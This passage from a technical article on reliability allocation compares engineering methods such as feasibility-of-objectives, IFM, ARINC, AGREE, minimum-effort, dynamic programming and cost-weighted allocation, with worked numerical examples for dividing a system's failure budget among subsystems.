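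Their data include both ratings and predicted failure rates for the same eight cards, so the original method can be compared with ARINC. The original method would give the processor card 40 percent of the budget, while ARINC would give it 12 percent. For the ACS card, the shares would be 1 percent and 19 percent. The two methods' rankings of the cards have a correlation of only about 0.29, which could easily arise by chance with eight cards. The comparison doesn't establish which method is better, since predicted rates are often wrong too, but it shows that engineers' ratings are not a dependable substitute for predictions.

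### The result as a first guess

Defenders of the method can reply that nobody should expect much precision at this stage. The Department calls allocation in general "approximate" and treats the goals as guidelines for finding out whether a design is feasible. If a team can't meet its goal with existing technology, the designers change the system and allocate again. On this view, the ratings only have to be good enough to start the process, and they make engineers think about each subsystem's difficulties before it is built.

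This is a fair defence of a rough method if the designers do revise the goals. But revision tends to correct goals that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient, because a team with a lenient goal has no reason to complain. In the radar example, the filter's makers would soon object to 0.27 failures per 100,000 hours, but the transmitter's makers might accept 51 without asking whether they could do better. Goals also become harder to change once a contractor has written them into agreements with suppliers.

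### More failures for newer technology

The method gives the largest allowances to the least mature technology, if the other ratings are equal. A guidance system rated 10 for state of the art is allowed to fail ten times as often as one rated 1. This is reasonable as a forecast, because engineers have had less time to find the faults in a new design. It also keeps the goal achievable, which is what "feasibility" in the method's name refers to.

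The method can still be a poor guide to which parts should improve. A new design may have many faults that are cheap to fix, while a mature one may already be close to the best achievable, so it would cost less to set the stricter goal for the new design. The method also gives a more lenient goal to a team that picks an untested technology over a proven one, so the other teams must meet stricter ones. Managers can avoid this by rating the technology that the task requires rather than the one the team prefers.

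*A comprehensive and practical reliability allocation method* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combines state of the art, working conditions and intricacy to estimate how cost rises with reliability, and accounts separately for the effects of each failure. The feasibility-of-objectives method has no rating for those effects. If guidance and auxiliary power had the same four ratings, they would get the same allowance even if losing guidance destroyed the vehicle and losing auxiliary power was only a nuisance.

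### The integrated factors method and its successors

The integrated factors method does include the effects of failure. Falcone, Silvestri and Di Bona's *Integrated Factors Method (IFM)* (2012) presents the technique, which the group had developed by 2002 and applied to an aerospace prototype. As Liaw and colleagues describe it, engineers rate each unit from 1 to 10 for complexity (K), functionality (F), effectiveness (O) and criticality (C), and calculate

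index = K · F · O / C

Each unit's share of the budget depends on its index. Dividing by criticality gives a smaller allowance to a unit whose failure matters more, so a unit with a criticality of 8 gets a quarter of the allowance of an otherwise identical unit with a criticality of 2. But the ratings still only rank the units, so Liaw and colleagues raise the same objection to multiplying and dividing them.

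Members of the group have since extended the method. *Validation and application of a reliability allocation technique* (Falcone, De Felice and colleagues, 2014) added indexes to help improve underperforming components and applied the extended method to an industrial system. The original method worked only for series systems, so *A New Method for Reliability Allocation* (Silvestri, Falcone and colleagues, 2015) proposed a version that also handles parallel units. *IFM target 2.0* (Di Bona, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) added maintenance factors and applied the method to two complex systems.

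Di Bona, Forcina and colleagues (2016), in *A-IFM reliability allocation model based on multicriteria approach*, changed how much each factor counts by adjusting the ratings with the analytic hierarchy process. In this technique, people compare factors two at a time, judge how much more important one is, and calculate weights from the answers. The paper compares this version with traditional methods on an aerospace prototype.

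Designers can give one factor more weight by raising its ratings to a power, but not by multiplying them by a constant. If the designers in the Department's six-subsystem example doubled every intricacy rating, all six products and their total would double, so the shares would stay the same. If they squared the intricacy ratings instead, guidance's allowance would rise from 284 to 368 and the structure's would fall from 73 to 38.

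Dai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A reliability allocation method for agricultural machinery based on AHP‐IFM*, found that earlier combinations of AHP and IFM could make the factor weights ineffective and leave the unit weights unbalanced. Their version corrects the unit weights with exponents and adds a factor that weakens the weights. They compared it with existing methods and data. Their case study was a no-till seeder, which plants seed in unploughed soil.

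Comparing allocation methods shows that they set different goals, but not which goals are better. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the finished equipment and see which teams met their goals and at what cost. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because a goal can affect how hard a team works. A simpler test would be to ask engineers to rate subsystems with long service records, without showing them the records, and compare the resulting shares with the actual failures.

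Changing the weights also does not remove the assumption that failure rates are constant. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems*, a systematic review of weighting methods, includes a case study of how this assumption limits their practical use.

### Landing pads on the Moon

Metzger and Autry (2022), in *The Cost of Lunar Landing Pads*, used the ratings to predict reliability rather than to set goals. Rocket exhaust on the Moon throws out dust and rocks fast enough to damage nearby equipment, so a base will probably need landing pads. Metzger and Autry compared eight ways of building one, each combining a method for the inner zone under the engines with a method for the outer zone. The construction machines were still under development, so they had no service records.

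Their model's predicted task times showed a weakness in the rating for performance time. Baking paving slabs for the outer zone would take 607 hours and got a 10, which left most other tasks with a 1. They therefore made the ratings proportional to the hours, allowing fractions below 1. Grading and compacting the inner zone, at 3.8 hours, got 0.06. A rating of 1 would have made its predicted failure rate about 16 times higher.

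The products served as relative failure rates. For the outer zone, the robots that fill the moulds and handle the slabs scored about 857, and the equipment for soaking the soil in polymer scored 0.77. To turn these figures into reliabilities, Metzger and Autry needed one fixed point. They assumed that the most reliable combination would complete the job 99 percent of the time. It uses microwaves to fuse the soil in the inner zone and polymer in the outer zone, and its products add up to 43.6. Those for a pad made entirely of slabs add up to 1,626, so its predicted reliability is

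0.99^(1,626 / 43.6) = 0.69

Assuming 99.9 percent reliability for the best combination would have given 96 percent for the slab pad. The ratio between the two failure rates, about 37 to 1, comes from the ratings and the predicted hours, not from observed failures.

They then used minimum-effort allocation to calculate how much each subsystem would have to improve for every combination to reach 99 percent reliability. The least reliable combination would need about 50 percent more spending on hardware development. Development was a small part of the total cost unless transport to the Moon became extremely cheap. Reliability therefore had little effect on which combination was best, and the ratings could be badly wrong without changing the choice.

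## Shares by cost of improvement

Unlike the ARINC method, cost-weighted allocation accounts for how expensive each subsystem is to improve. To find the cheapest set of goals that meets the system's requirement, designers must know what each improvement would cost.

### Equal marginal cost

Write q_i for the failure probability that subsystem i may have over the mission, and C_i(q_i) for the cost of getting it that low. When the probabilities are small, a series system fails with a probability close to their sum. If the goal allows the system a failure probability of Q, the task is to

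minimize C1(q1) + C2(q2) + … + Cn(qn)

subject to q1 + q2 + … + qn = Q

Suppose that $1,000 more for the transmitter would lower its failure probability by 0.002, while $1,000 less for the coder would raise its failure probability by only 0.0005. Moving the money from the coder to the transmitter makes the system more reliable at no extra cost. Designers can improve any plan that contains such a difference, so in the cheapest plan the last $1,000 buys the same reduction in every subsystem. In terms of the slopes of the cost curves,

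−dC_i/dq_i = μ for every subsystem i

The number μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the cost per unit of reduction in the system's failure probability, measured at the point where the designers stop. The rule also applies when the budget is fixed instead of the reliability goal, and the designers want the most reliable system it can buy. Kang, Xie and Wei (2023) cite models of both kinds.

The rule assumes diminishing returns, so that each further reduction costs more than the one before. If later reductions get cheaper, for instance because a new production line has already been paid for, a plan with equal slopes may be the most expensive one. The rule also does not apply to a subsystem that is already better than its share requires. Making it worse would not recover the money spent on it, so its goal is set at the level it already achieves. Finally, the costs of improving each subsystem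 must be separate. A better cooling fan might help every circuit in a cabinet, and a sum of individual cost curves cannot account for that shared expense.

Two simple curves show how the shares depend on cost. If halving a subsystem's failure probability always doubles its cost, then C_i = a_i/q_i, where a_i measures how expensive that subsystem is. The slope is a_i/q_i², and setting it to the same value everywhere gives

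q_i = Q · √a_i / (√a1 + √a2 + … + √an)

If every halving costs the same fixed amount, then C_i = a_i · ln(1/q_i). The slope is a_i/q_i, and the shares become

q_i = Q · a_i / (a1 + a2 + … + an)

Suppose two subsystems have a1 = 1 and a2 = 4, and the permitted failure probability is 0.03. The first curve gives them 0.01 and 0.02, and the second gives them 0.006 and 0.024. The more expensive subsystem gets the larger share under both curves, but the size of that share depends on the curve's shape.

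The second curve follows from a rule of thumb in Rechtin's 1991 textbook on systems architecture. As Jones explains it in *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, halving a system's failure rate takes as much effort as developing the system did. The constant a_i is then proportional to the original development cost. If one subsystem cost ten times as much to develop as another, it would get ten times the failure budget, whatever their present failure rates, unless one of them was already better than its share. ARINC's shares would be the cheapest only if development costs were proportional to failure rates.

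### Albert's minimum-effort algorithm

In 1958 Albert published an algorithm that can be used without knowing the subsystems' effort function, provided they all share the same one. The effort function G(R, R*) is the amount of effort needed to raise a subsystem's reliability from R to R*, where effort can mean money, engineers' time or tests. The Department of Defense included the algorithm in the 1988 handbook as "minimization of effort".

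Davison (1972), in *The Use of Lagrangian Multipliers for Optimum Reliability Allocation*, lists the conditions for this method. The subsystems must be in series and fail independently, and their present reliabilities must be well established. All the subsystems must have the same effort function, and a given increase in reliability must take at least as much effort from a high starting point as from a low one.

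Raising any one subsystem's reliability by 1 percent of its present value raises the system's reliability by 1 percent. Under Albert's conditions, that increase takes the least effort in the weakest subsystem. The designers should therefore improve the weakest subsystem until it matches the second weakest, then improve those two together until they match the third, and continue until the system meets its goal.

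The algorithm finds the stopping point directly. Number the subsystems from the least reliable to the most reliable, and let r_j be the level that the first j would have to reach if the others stayed as they are:

r_j = [R* / (R_(j+1) · … · R_n)]^(1/j)

The number of subsystems to improve is the largest j for which R_j is below r_j.

In the Department's example, subsystems B, C and A have reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Together they give the system 0.612, and the goal is 0.70. The three possible levels are

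B alone: 0.70 / (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.915

B and C: (0.70 / 0.90)^(1/2) = 0.882

all three: 0.70^(1/3) = 0.888

Subsystem C needs improvement because it is below 0.882, but subsystem A does not because it is already above 0.888. The cheapest plan raises B and C to 0.882 and leaves A at 0.90, which gives the system a reliability of 0.882 × 0.882 × 0.90 = 0.70.

Suppose each halving of a subsystem's failure probability takes one unit of effort. Raising B alone to 0.915 would take 1.23 units, while the algorithm's plan takes 1.11. The plan would be the same for any other effort function that meets the algorithm's conditions, but the effort saved would differ.

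The condition that all subsystems share one effort function is hard to satisfy. Davison thought it would probably hold only for identical components, which is "seldom the case", and the Department warned that a real effort function may not meet the assumptions. Suppose that halving C's failure probability takes five units of effort instead of one. The plan that takes the least effort is now to leave C alone and raise both A and B to about 0.907, for 1.22 units. Designers following the algorithm would still improve C and leave A alone, which would take 2.49 units, about twice as much.

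Later work relaxed other conditions. *Extension of Minimum Effort Method for Non‐Series‐Parallel Systems* (1989) applied the method to systems that don't reduce to series and parallel groups, and listed several possible effort functions. Winterbottom and a co-author (1986) considered how to distribute development effort when component reliabilities are uncertain at various stages of development.

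### Dynamic programming

If the subsystems have different effort functions, designers can use dynamic programming, which turns one large decision into a series of smaller ones. The Department works through an example in an appendix to the 1988 handbook. Three subsystems have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97, so the system's reliability is 0.875. The goal is 0.90. The table shows the cost of raising each subsystem from its present level, in thousands of dollars.

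| New reliability | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.96 | 1.0 | 20.0 | – |
| 0.97 | 3.9 | 46.0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 16.5 | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| 0.99 | 34.0 | 126.8 | 55.6 |
| 0.995 | 65.0 | 179.8 | 99.7 |

The calculation has three stages:

1. For every reliability that subsystems 2 and 3 could have together, find the cheapest level of subsystem 1 that would bring the system to 0.90. If they stay at 0.95 and 0.97, their product is 0.9215. Subsystem 1 then has to reach 0.98, at a cost of $16,500, because 0.97 would give the system only 0.894.
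2. For each level of subsystem 3, find the cheapest level of subsystem 2, adding the cost that the first stage found for subsystem 1. With subsystem 3 at 0.97, leaving subsystem 2 alone makes the total $16,500. Raising it to 0.96 would cost $20,000 and save some of the work on subsystem 1, but the total would be $23,900.
3. Compare the levels of subsystem 3. At 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, the lowest totals are $16,500, $28,900, $56,600 and $100,700.

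The cheapest plan therefore raises subsystem 1 to 0.98 and leaves the other two unchanged. The system's reliability is then 0.903, slightly above the goal, because the table lists only certain levels.

Because subsystems 1 and 2 both start at 0.95, Albert's algorithm would raise them to the same level, about 0.963. The cheapest plan in the table that improves both subsystems costs $23,900, 45 percent more than the best plan.

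This example has only 144 combinations, so an engineer could check them all. Twenty subsystems with six levels each would have more than three thousand trillion. Dynamic programming reduces the work by keeping only the cheapest way to reach a given reliability at each stage and ignoring the more expensive ways in later stages. It needs only a table of costs, so it works even when costs jump suddenly and a rule based on slopes would fail. The Department warned that the number of calculations could still be very large for a complex system.

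The result also shows which cost estimates most need to be accurate. If the other figures are right, the plan remains the cheapest unless raising subsystem 1 to 0.98 costs more than $23,900. The estimate of $126,800 for raising subsystem 2 to 0.99 could be off by a factor of three in either direction without changing the plan.

### Breipohl's cost curve

A table like the Department's requires a separate estimate for every level. To manage with two estimates for each failure event, Breipohl assumed a general shape for the cost curve in 1960. He started with exp(−X), where X is the failure probability, because it is always positive and rises as failures become rarer. But this curve puts a finite price on perfect reliability, so he divided by X and added two constants:

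cost = K1 · exp(−K2 · X) / X

The constants come from two points on the curve. In his example, a failure probability of 0.01 costs $10,000, and getting it down to 0.008 costs $5,000 more. Multiplying each total cost by its failure probability gives

K1 · exp(−0.010 · K2) = 10,000 × 0.010 = 100

K1 · exp(−0.008 · K2) = 15,000 × 0.008 = 120

Dividing the second equation by the first gives exp(0.002 · K2) = 1.2, so K2 = 500 · ln(1.2) ≈ 91. Substituting this into the first equation gives K1 ≈ 248.

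Breipohl acknowledged that many other curves would fit the same two points, and said he chose this one because it seemed reasonable and was mathematically simple. The choice of curve matters most far from those points. For example, a power curve, in which halving the failure probability always multiplies the cost by the same factor, can also be drawn through them. At a failure probability of 0.001, Breipohl's curve gives a cost of about $227,000, while the power curve gives about $656,000.

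He argued in defence that designers who use no curve at all are choosing arbitrarily among the possible allocations. That is a reasonable argument for using a rough curve, but not for trusting the total cost calculated from it. His example with three failure events in series shows the difference. The permitted total is 0.01. The last column shows the goals that power curves through the same points would give.

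| Event | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 0.005 | Goal from Breipohl's curve | Goal from a power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $100,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |
| B | $20,000 | $100,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 |
| C | $10,000 | $200,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 |

(Breipohl's paper prints B's goal as 0.0034, but only 0.0024 fits his total.)

Each goal depends on how much it costs to reduce the failure probability further. Event B's cost rises the least, so it gets the strictest goal even though it costs the most at 0.01. All three goals are below 0.005, outside the range of the estimates, so they rely on extrapolation. Even so, the goals from the two curves differ by less than 10 percent, while the predicted total cost is about $0.9 million with Breipohl's curve and $1.3 million with the power curve.

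Breipohl also offered a rougher method for designers who can't draw whole curves. They compare how much a small improvement in each component would cost and how much it would help the system, make the improvement that helps most for the money, and repeat. They need only relative costs, such as one improvement costing twice as much as another. Engineers can probably judge these more reliably than they can price a component ten times better than any they have built.

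### Improving a subsystem by adding spares

The cost curve is easiest to work out when the only way to improve a subsystem is to add spare copies, because each copy has a price. *Comparison of Reliability Allocation Optimization Methods* (Spivey, 1969) used this case to test three ways of finding the cheapest plan that meets a system reliability goal of 0.998. A computer generated 20 subsystems in series, with unit costs chosen at random between 0 and 1,000 and reliabilities between 0.5 and 1. A subsystem worked if at least one copy did, and N copies cost N times as much as one.

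The first method, from Kettelle's *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, was a form of dynamic programming that guarantees the cheapest plan. The second added one spare at a time, always choosing the one that increased the system's reliability most for its cost. The third set a price on reliability, worked out the best number of copies for each subsystem at that price, and adjusted the price until the system met its goal.

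| Method | Cost compared with the cheapest plan | Computer time |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | the cheapest | 9 min 55 s |
| One spare at a time | within 0.6% | 50 s |
| Price on reliability (Lagrange multiplier) | within 0.5% | 36 s |

Both quicker methods apply the rule of equal marginal cost, but they slightly missed the cheapest plan because designers can't buy part of a spare. The method that set a price, for example, overshot the goal, reaching a reliability of 0.99808. Dynamic programming also needed about 50 times as much memory as either of the others, and Spivey judged the price method the best of the three.

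A single random system can't show how the quicker methods perform in general. *Solving a Relaxed Min-Cost Redundancy Allocation Model* notes that problems of this type are broadly NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But an error of half a percent is much smaller than the likely error in most cost estimates, so most designers would gain more from better estimates than from a better algorithm.

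Spivey's assumption that copies fail independently is a more serious problem. If the 20 subsystems shared the failure budget of 0.002 equally, each could fail in one of every 10,000 missions. The least reliable unit fails half the time, so its subsystem would need 14 independent copies to meet that limit. With the beta factor of 0.1 used earlier, the subsystem would fail in at least 5 percent of missions however many copies it had.

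Jones has the same difficulty in comparing spares with redesign. Jones assumes that a unit with failure probability F costs C0 · (F0/F)^a, where C0 and F0 are its original cost and failure probability and a measures how steeply the cost rises. With N independent copies and a required failure probability of Ff for the whole group, the cheapest number of copies is

N = −a · ln(Ff)

For a = 1 and a goal of 0.001, this means about seven copies, each allowed a 37 percent chance of failure. But Jones also says common causes may account for up to a tenth of a new design's failure probability. At a tenth, all seven copies would fail together in nearly 4 percent of missions, about 37 times the permitted figure. To meet the goal, the designers would first have to redesign the unit so that it failed in less than 1 percent of missions.

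### NASA's attempt to price reliability

Except in the case of identical spares, engineers have struggled to find out what reliability costs. NASA managers, for example, kept asking how much it would cost to raise a system's reliability from 95 percent to 97 or 99. In *Proposed Reliability Cost-Model*, Delionback (1973) tried to provide a way to estimate this. He found that people had recognised the need for some time but had produced almost no methods. He called his own proposal "not a working model", and its sample curves showed relative costs rather than dollars.

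Part of the difficulty was that the effect of some spending was much less clear. Replacing commercial parts with high-reliability ones usually brings a predictable improvement, which Delionback called "hard". Campaigns to remind workers that astronauts' lives depended on them were "soft", because nobody could say how much reliability they added. An approach that worked for electronics might also be useless or unavailable for mechanical equipment.

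It was also unclear which costs to count. Engineers could plot reliability against the price of one subsystem, the spending on reliability alone, the price of the whole system, or the cost of the entire programme including management. Each choice gives a different curve. Contractors' accounts weren't organised to supply the data. An inspection that improves reliability may also improve quality and safety, so its cost doesn't belong in any single account.

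The Titan II rocket shows how hard it is to estimate a cost curve from a real project. A standard Titan II cost $5 million, while the version that launched astronauts in the Gemini programme cost $23 million on average. The extra $18 million paid for spare flight controls and for "man-rating", the work of making a rocket safe enough to carry people. Man-rating included a system that detected malfunctions and helped the crew decide whether to abort, which can save the crew without preventing the failure. The total therefore doesn't show how much was spent on making the rocket fail less often.

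Delionback's way of combining the subsystems' curves could not have produced an allocation either, because he multiplied their relative costs with every subsystem at the same reliability. Finding the cheapest allocation requires adding the costs and letting the reliabilities differ. He was still optimistic that an operational model was possible if aerospace companies supplied enough data. He suggested a pilot project in which engineers would vary the reliability of actual hardware under controlled conditions, which would have provided much better evidence than old accounts.

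### Later evidence on cost curves

Five decades after Delionback's proposal, Jones, also at NASA, wrote that data on the cost of gradually improving a single system "seems unavailable". Engineers have instead proposed various formulas, and Jones found that power curves with an exponent a between about 0.25 and 2.5 could approximate them. Halving the failure rate raises the cost by 19 percent when a is 0.25 and multiplies it by more than five when a is 2.5.

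The lower figure comes from Alexander's 1988 RAND study of military equipment, which Jones summarizes. Alexander found that a 10 percent increase in the time between failures would add 5 percent to development spending, a doubling would add 20 percent, and a fivefold increase would add at least 50 percent. Alexander described these as increasing returns because the time between failures grew faster than the spending. However, the returns diminish when measured by failures avoided. Increasing spending by 20 percent removes half of the failures, but adding at least another 30 percent removes only a further three-tenths of the original number. The rule of equal marginal cost could therefore still apply.

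Forbes, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Developing a Reliability Investment Model*, fitted a formula to 17 defense programmes, and believed it was the first of its kind. Their consulting organization, LMI, had come across the pattern unexpectedly a year earlier in data from a handful of programmes. The formula is

investment = unit cost × (improvement / 0.3659)^2.119

Here the unit cost is the average cost of producing one item, such as an aircraft or vehicle. The improvement is the fractional increase in the time between failures, so doubling that time counts as 1. Doubling it would cost about 8.4 times the unit cost, and increasing it fivefold would cost about 159 times the unit cost.

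This figure can't be compared directly with Alexander's 20 percent, which looks much lower, because the two are proportions of different things. Jones, who repeats the formula from a later paper, describes the spending as a multiple of the original investment, whereas Forbes and colleagues divided it by the production cost of one unit. For a hypothetical aircraft that costs $1 billion to develop and $20 million per unit to build, doubling the time between failures would cost about $170 million by the LMI formula and $200 million by Alexander's figures. A fivefold increase would cost $3.2 billion by the formula and $500 million or more by Alexander's figures. The estimates therefore differ mainly in how steeply the cost climbs after the first improvements.

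Another data set in Jones's comparison, from five defense systems, suggests that halving failures makes a system cost about 12 times as much. Here too, "original cost" may mean the cost of one unit, since the largest investment was 2,980 times that amount, an implausible multiple of a development budget.

Forbes and colleagues acknowledged limits in their data. Many programmes don't record spending on reliability separately, and the researchers relied on reliability figures that others had calculated. They also fitted the formula on logarithmic scales, which cannot include a programme that spent money and achieved no improvement. If such programmes exist, the true average cost is higher than the formula estimates.

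The formula also has a problem when used for allocation. Each programme supplied one point, so the formula describes how costs differ among whole aircraft and vehicles. A designer can't use it to predict whether the transmitter in a new radio will be harder to improve than the receiver. It would give both parts curves of the same shape, scaled only by their production costs, but the cheapest allocation depends on how much harder one part is to improve than the other.

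A more promising approach derives the curve from the way engineers find and fix faults. Forbes and colleagues built such a model for the period when engineers test a system, analyze its failures and correct the causes. If the managers intend to fix every type of failure that appears, the fraction of the original failure rate that remains is

1 − d + d / (1 + τ)

where τ is the amount of testing in suitable units and d is the average fraction of a fault's failures that a fix removes, typically about 0.7. After one unit of testing, 65 percent of the original failure rate remains. Three units reduce it to 47.5 percent and seven units to about 39 percent. Each halving of the removable failures takes twice as much additional testing as the one before, because the faults still to be found show themselves less and less often. However long the testing continues, the rate never falls below 30 percent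 of the original.

This explains why returns diminish, and a team can estimate its own curve from its test results. The evidence for the model was limited in 2008, since the researchers had only experts' estimates for the testing period, all for ground systems. One of the researchers later developed the approach with colleagues. Lee's *Estimating Cost and Schedule of Reliability Improvement* uses it to plan the cheapest or fastest programme of improvement and testing, with an example from an actual programme. The drawback for allocation is that designers usually have to set the first goals before there is anything to test.

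Commercial software lets designers allocate reliability without cost data, although ReliaWiki's *Reliability Allocation* advises them to quantify each component's cost curve before improving anything, because otherwise the system may be needlessly expensive. In ReliaSoft's *Reliability Allocation and Optimization using BlockSim*, a "feasibility" value sets how steeply a component's cost rises with its reliability. If an engineer picks that value by judgment, the method depends on an expert's rating, as the feasibility-of-objectives method does, but the software uses the rating to calculate a cost.

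### When the curves are wrong

An allocation can still be useful when the cost curves are inaccurate, because the total cost changes slowly near the cheapest plan. In the earlier example with costs of 1/q1 and 4/q2, the best shares of 0.01 and 0.02 cost 300 units. A designer who didn't know about the fourfold difference and set both goals at 0.015 would spend 333 units, or 11 percent more. With a hundredfold difference, equal goals would cost 67 percent more than the best ones. Rough estimates are therefore good enough if they identify the subsystems that are far more expensive to improve than the rest.

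Errors do more damage when a subsystem is close to the limit of what anyone can build. A smooth curve fitted to the costs of two moderate reliabilities doesn't show where the cost starts to rise steeply, so the designers may set a goal that is unachievable at any cost. Asking each team for the highest reliability it thinks it could achieve, as well as for the two costs, would help catch this. But each team would then have a reason to understate its limit, because the other teams would have to make up the difference.

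## One system divided five ways, and how to choose a method

The five methods can set very different goals for the same system. Take an invented system of four subsystems in series, A to D, with a reliability goal of 0.90. Any subsystem's failure stops the system, so every importance factor is 1, and all four run for the whole mission. The designers know the following:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
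| Modules | 20 | 30 | 200 | 50 |
| Past failure rate (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Product of the four ratings | 1,200 | 600 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Cost constant, a | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Reducing a subsystem's failure probability to q costs a/q, so halving the probability doubles the cost. Jones cites a rule of thumb for websites that implies the same curve: each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, costs ten times as much.

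Q is the failure probability that the system's goal allows, which is 0.10. The next table shows the percentage of Q that each method gives each subsystem, and the total cost, in units of 1/Q, of meeting the subsystem goals.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 72 |
| AGREE | 6.7 | 10 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 92.5 |
| ARINC | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 74 |
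| Feasibility of objectives | 30 | 15 | 40 | 15 | 79.2 |
| Cost-weighted | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 | 64 |

All five divisions meet the system's goal. But subsystems B and C may each fail in 2.5 percent of missions under equal apportionment, while under AGREE B may fail in 1 percent and C in 6.7 percent.

The cost-weighted division will necessarily come first when the methods are compared on cost, but another measure would favour another method. Suppose the system fails twice as often as its goal allows, and the managers want to spread the improvement evenly. ARINC does this exactly, because every team has to halve its failure rate. AGREE requires B's team to cut its rate by a factor of five. Equal apportionment requires a factor of four from C's team and no improvement from A's or D's, and the feasibility method would let A's failure rate rise slightly.

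### Why equal shares came second

Equal apportionment uses only the number of subsystems, yet it costs less here than three methods that use more information. Those methods rely on module counts, past failure rates, and engineers' ratings of how hard they expect the job to be, none of which measures what an improvement would cost.

Subsystem D has a good record, so ARINC gives it a small share of the budget. But D is as expensive to improve as B, and meeting D's goal costs 32 units under ARINC, compared with 16 in the cheapest division. AGREE has a similar problem with B, which gets a tenth of the budget because it has a tenth of the modules. B accounts for 40 of the 92.5 units that AGREE's division costs in total.

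Write s_i for the share that a method gives subsystem i, and b_i for its share in the cheapest division. With this cost curve, the extra cost as a fraction of the minimum is

(b1 − s1)²/s1 + (b2 − s2)²/s2 + … + (bn − sn)²/sn

Because s_i is in the denominator of each term, giving a subsystem too little of the budget costs more than giving it too much. ARINC gives D 12.5 percentage points too little, which adds 12.5 percent to the total cost, and C 12.5 points too much, which adds only 3.1 percent. Equal apportionment gives each subsystem 1/n of the budget, so with this curve its total cost is at most n times the minimum. An unequal division has no such limit, because the cost of meeting a share grows without bound as the share approaches zero.

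The methods' ranking by cost depends heavily on the inputs. If D's past failure rate were 2 instead of 1, ARINC's total cost would drop to 65.3. If C's cost constant were 11 instead of 9, ARINC would cost 78 and equal apportionment 80. If that constant were above about 17, equal apportionment would be the most expensive of the five. If costs rose with the square of the number of modules, giving constants of 4, 9, 400 and 25, AGREE would produce the cheapest possible division, at 900 units, while equal apportionment would cost 1,752.

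The steepness of the cost curve matters even more. If the cost is written as a/q^p, the figures so far have used p = 1. Jones approximates published formulas and data with exponents from 0.25, for Alexander's figures on military equipment, to 4.2, for five defense systems. For each exponent, the table shows each division's cost as a multiple of the cheapest division's cost.

| Exponent p | Equal | AGREE | ARINC | Feasibility |
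|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 4.2 | 1.23 | 32 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

If costs rise slowly, it hardly matters which method the designers use. If costs rise steeply, small shares become very expensive, and the cheapest division is closer to equal, at 19.5, 25.4, 29.7 and 25.4 percent. The exponent of 4.2 comes from comparing different systems, so it may not describe the cost of improving any one of them. But designers who suspect that costs rise steeply have a good reason to avoid very uneven shares.

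### Making do with rough information

Rough cost estimates are good enough in this example too. Suppose p is 1 but each of the four cost constants could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. In the worst case, the division based on these estimates would cost 72 units, the same as equal apportionment.

Using the wrong kind of information raises the cost more than using a quick algorithm does. Dividing the budget by modules, past failures or ratings adds 16 to 45 percent to the lowest cost, whereas the quick algorithms in Spivey's test added at most 0.6 percent.

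Designers with no cost estimates can protect themselves by averaging a method's shares with equal ones. Averaging AGREE's shares with equal ones, for instance, gives 15.8, 17.5, 45.8 and 20.8 percent, at a total cost of 68. The total is 66.7 with ARINC and 71.3 with the feasibility method, and all three are below the 72 for equal shares alone. The averaged division can't cost more than the average of the two original costs, though it won't always cost less than both, and it gives every subsystem at least half an equal share.

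### What each method needs

The next table sets out what each method needs, and which way its goals tend to be wrong if the designers don't have it.

| Method | Independence | Failure rates | Cost of improvement | Subsystem definition | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | Matters little in series | Needs none | Treats every subsystem as equally expensive | A list of blocks, preferably of similar size | Too strict for large or difficult subsystems, too lenient for easy ones |
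| AGREE | Matters little in series, but a lot if subsystems back each other up | Assumes constant rates and modules that fail equally often | Ignores it | Module counts, importance factors and operating times | Too lenient where someone overcounts modules or understates importance |
| ARINC | Matters little in series | Needs constant rates, correct at least in proportion | Ignores it | Blocks that match equipment with a record | Too lenient where the rates are too high, too strict where little room for improvement remains |
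| Feasibility of objectives | Matters little in series | Uses ratings instead, but assumes constant rates | Ignores it | Enough detail for engineers to rate each block | Too lenient where raters exaggerate the difficulty, too strict for subsystems with low ratings |
| Cost-weighted | Matters little in series, but a lot if the improvement consists of adding spares | Needs present reliabilities if the designers are improving an existing system | Needs a separate cost curve for each subsystem | Enough detail to price improvements | Too strict where estimates understate the cost, too lenient where they overstate it |

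In a series system where any part's failure causes the system to fail, giving a part the wrong share usually wastes money without endangering the goal, because the shares still add up to 100 percent. It is more dangerous to understate an importance factor or to ignore a cause of failure that can disable a part and its spares together.

Published comparisons support most of the table. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* examines nine weighting methods, including AGREE, ARINC and feasibility of objectives. It finds that none allows for dependent failures, failure rates that change over time, or limits on cost, size and weight. It disagrees with the table about how much independence matters, saying that allocation without considering dependence "does not make any sense". In one of its examples, a laptop's cooling fan fails and the electronics nearby overheat.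 As with the pump beside the hot engine, designers can allow for this by estimating how likely the electronics are to fail inside the laptop.

An example in the same review shows how assuming a constant failure rate can affect the result. Eight electronic units in a machine tool failed after times ranging from 190 to 15,601 hours. A constant failure rate fitted to these times gives a reliability of 0.83 at 1,000 hours. A Weibull curve, which lets the rate change with age, gives 0.71. If subsystem B were one of these units, using 0.71 instead of 0.83 would raise its share under ARINC from 25 to 38 percent. Two of the eight units had failed by 1,000 hours, which doesn't establish which figure is right. The fitting method also matters. The review's constant-rate fit implies a mean of 5,493 hours, but the plain average of the eight times is 4,419 hours. Using the plain average would lower 0.83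 to 0.80.

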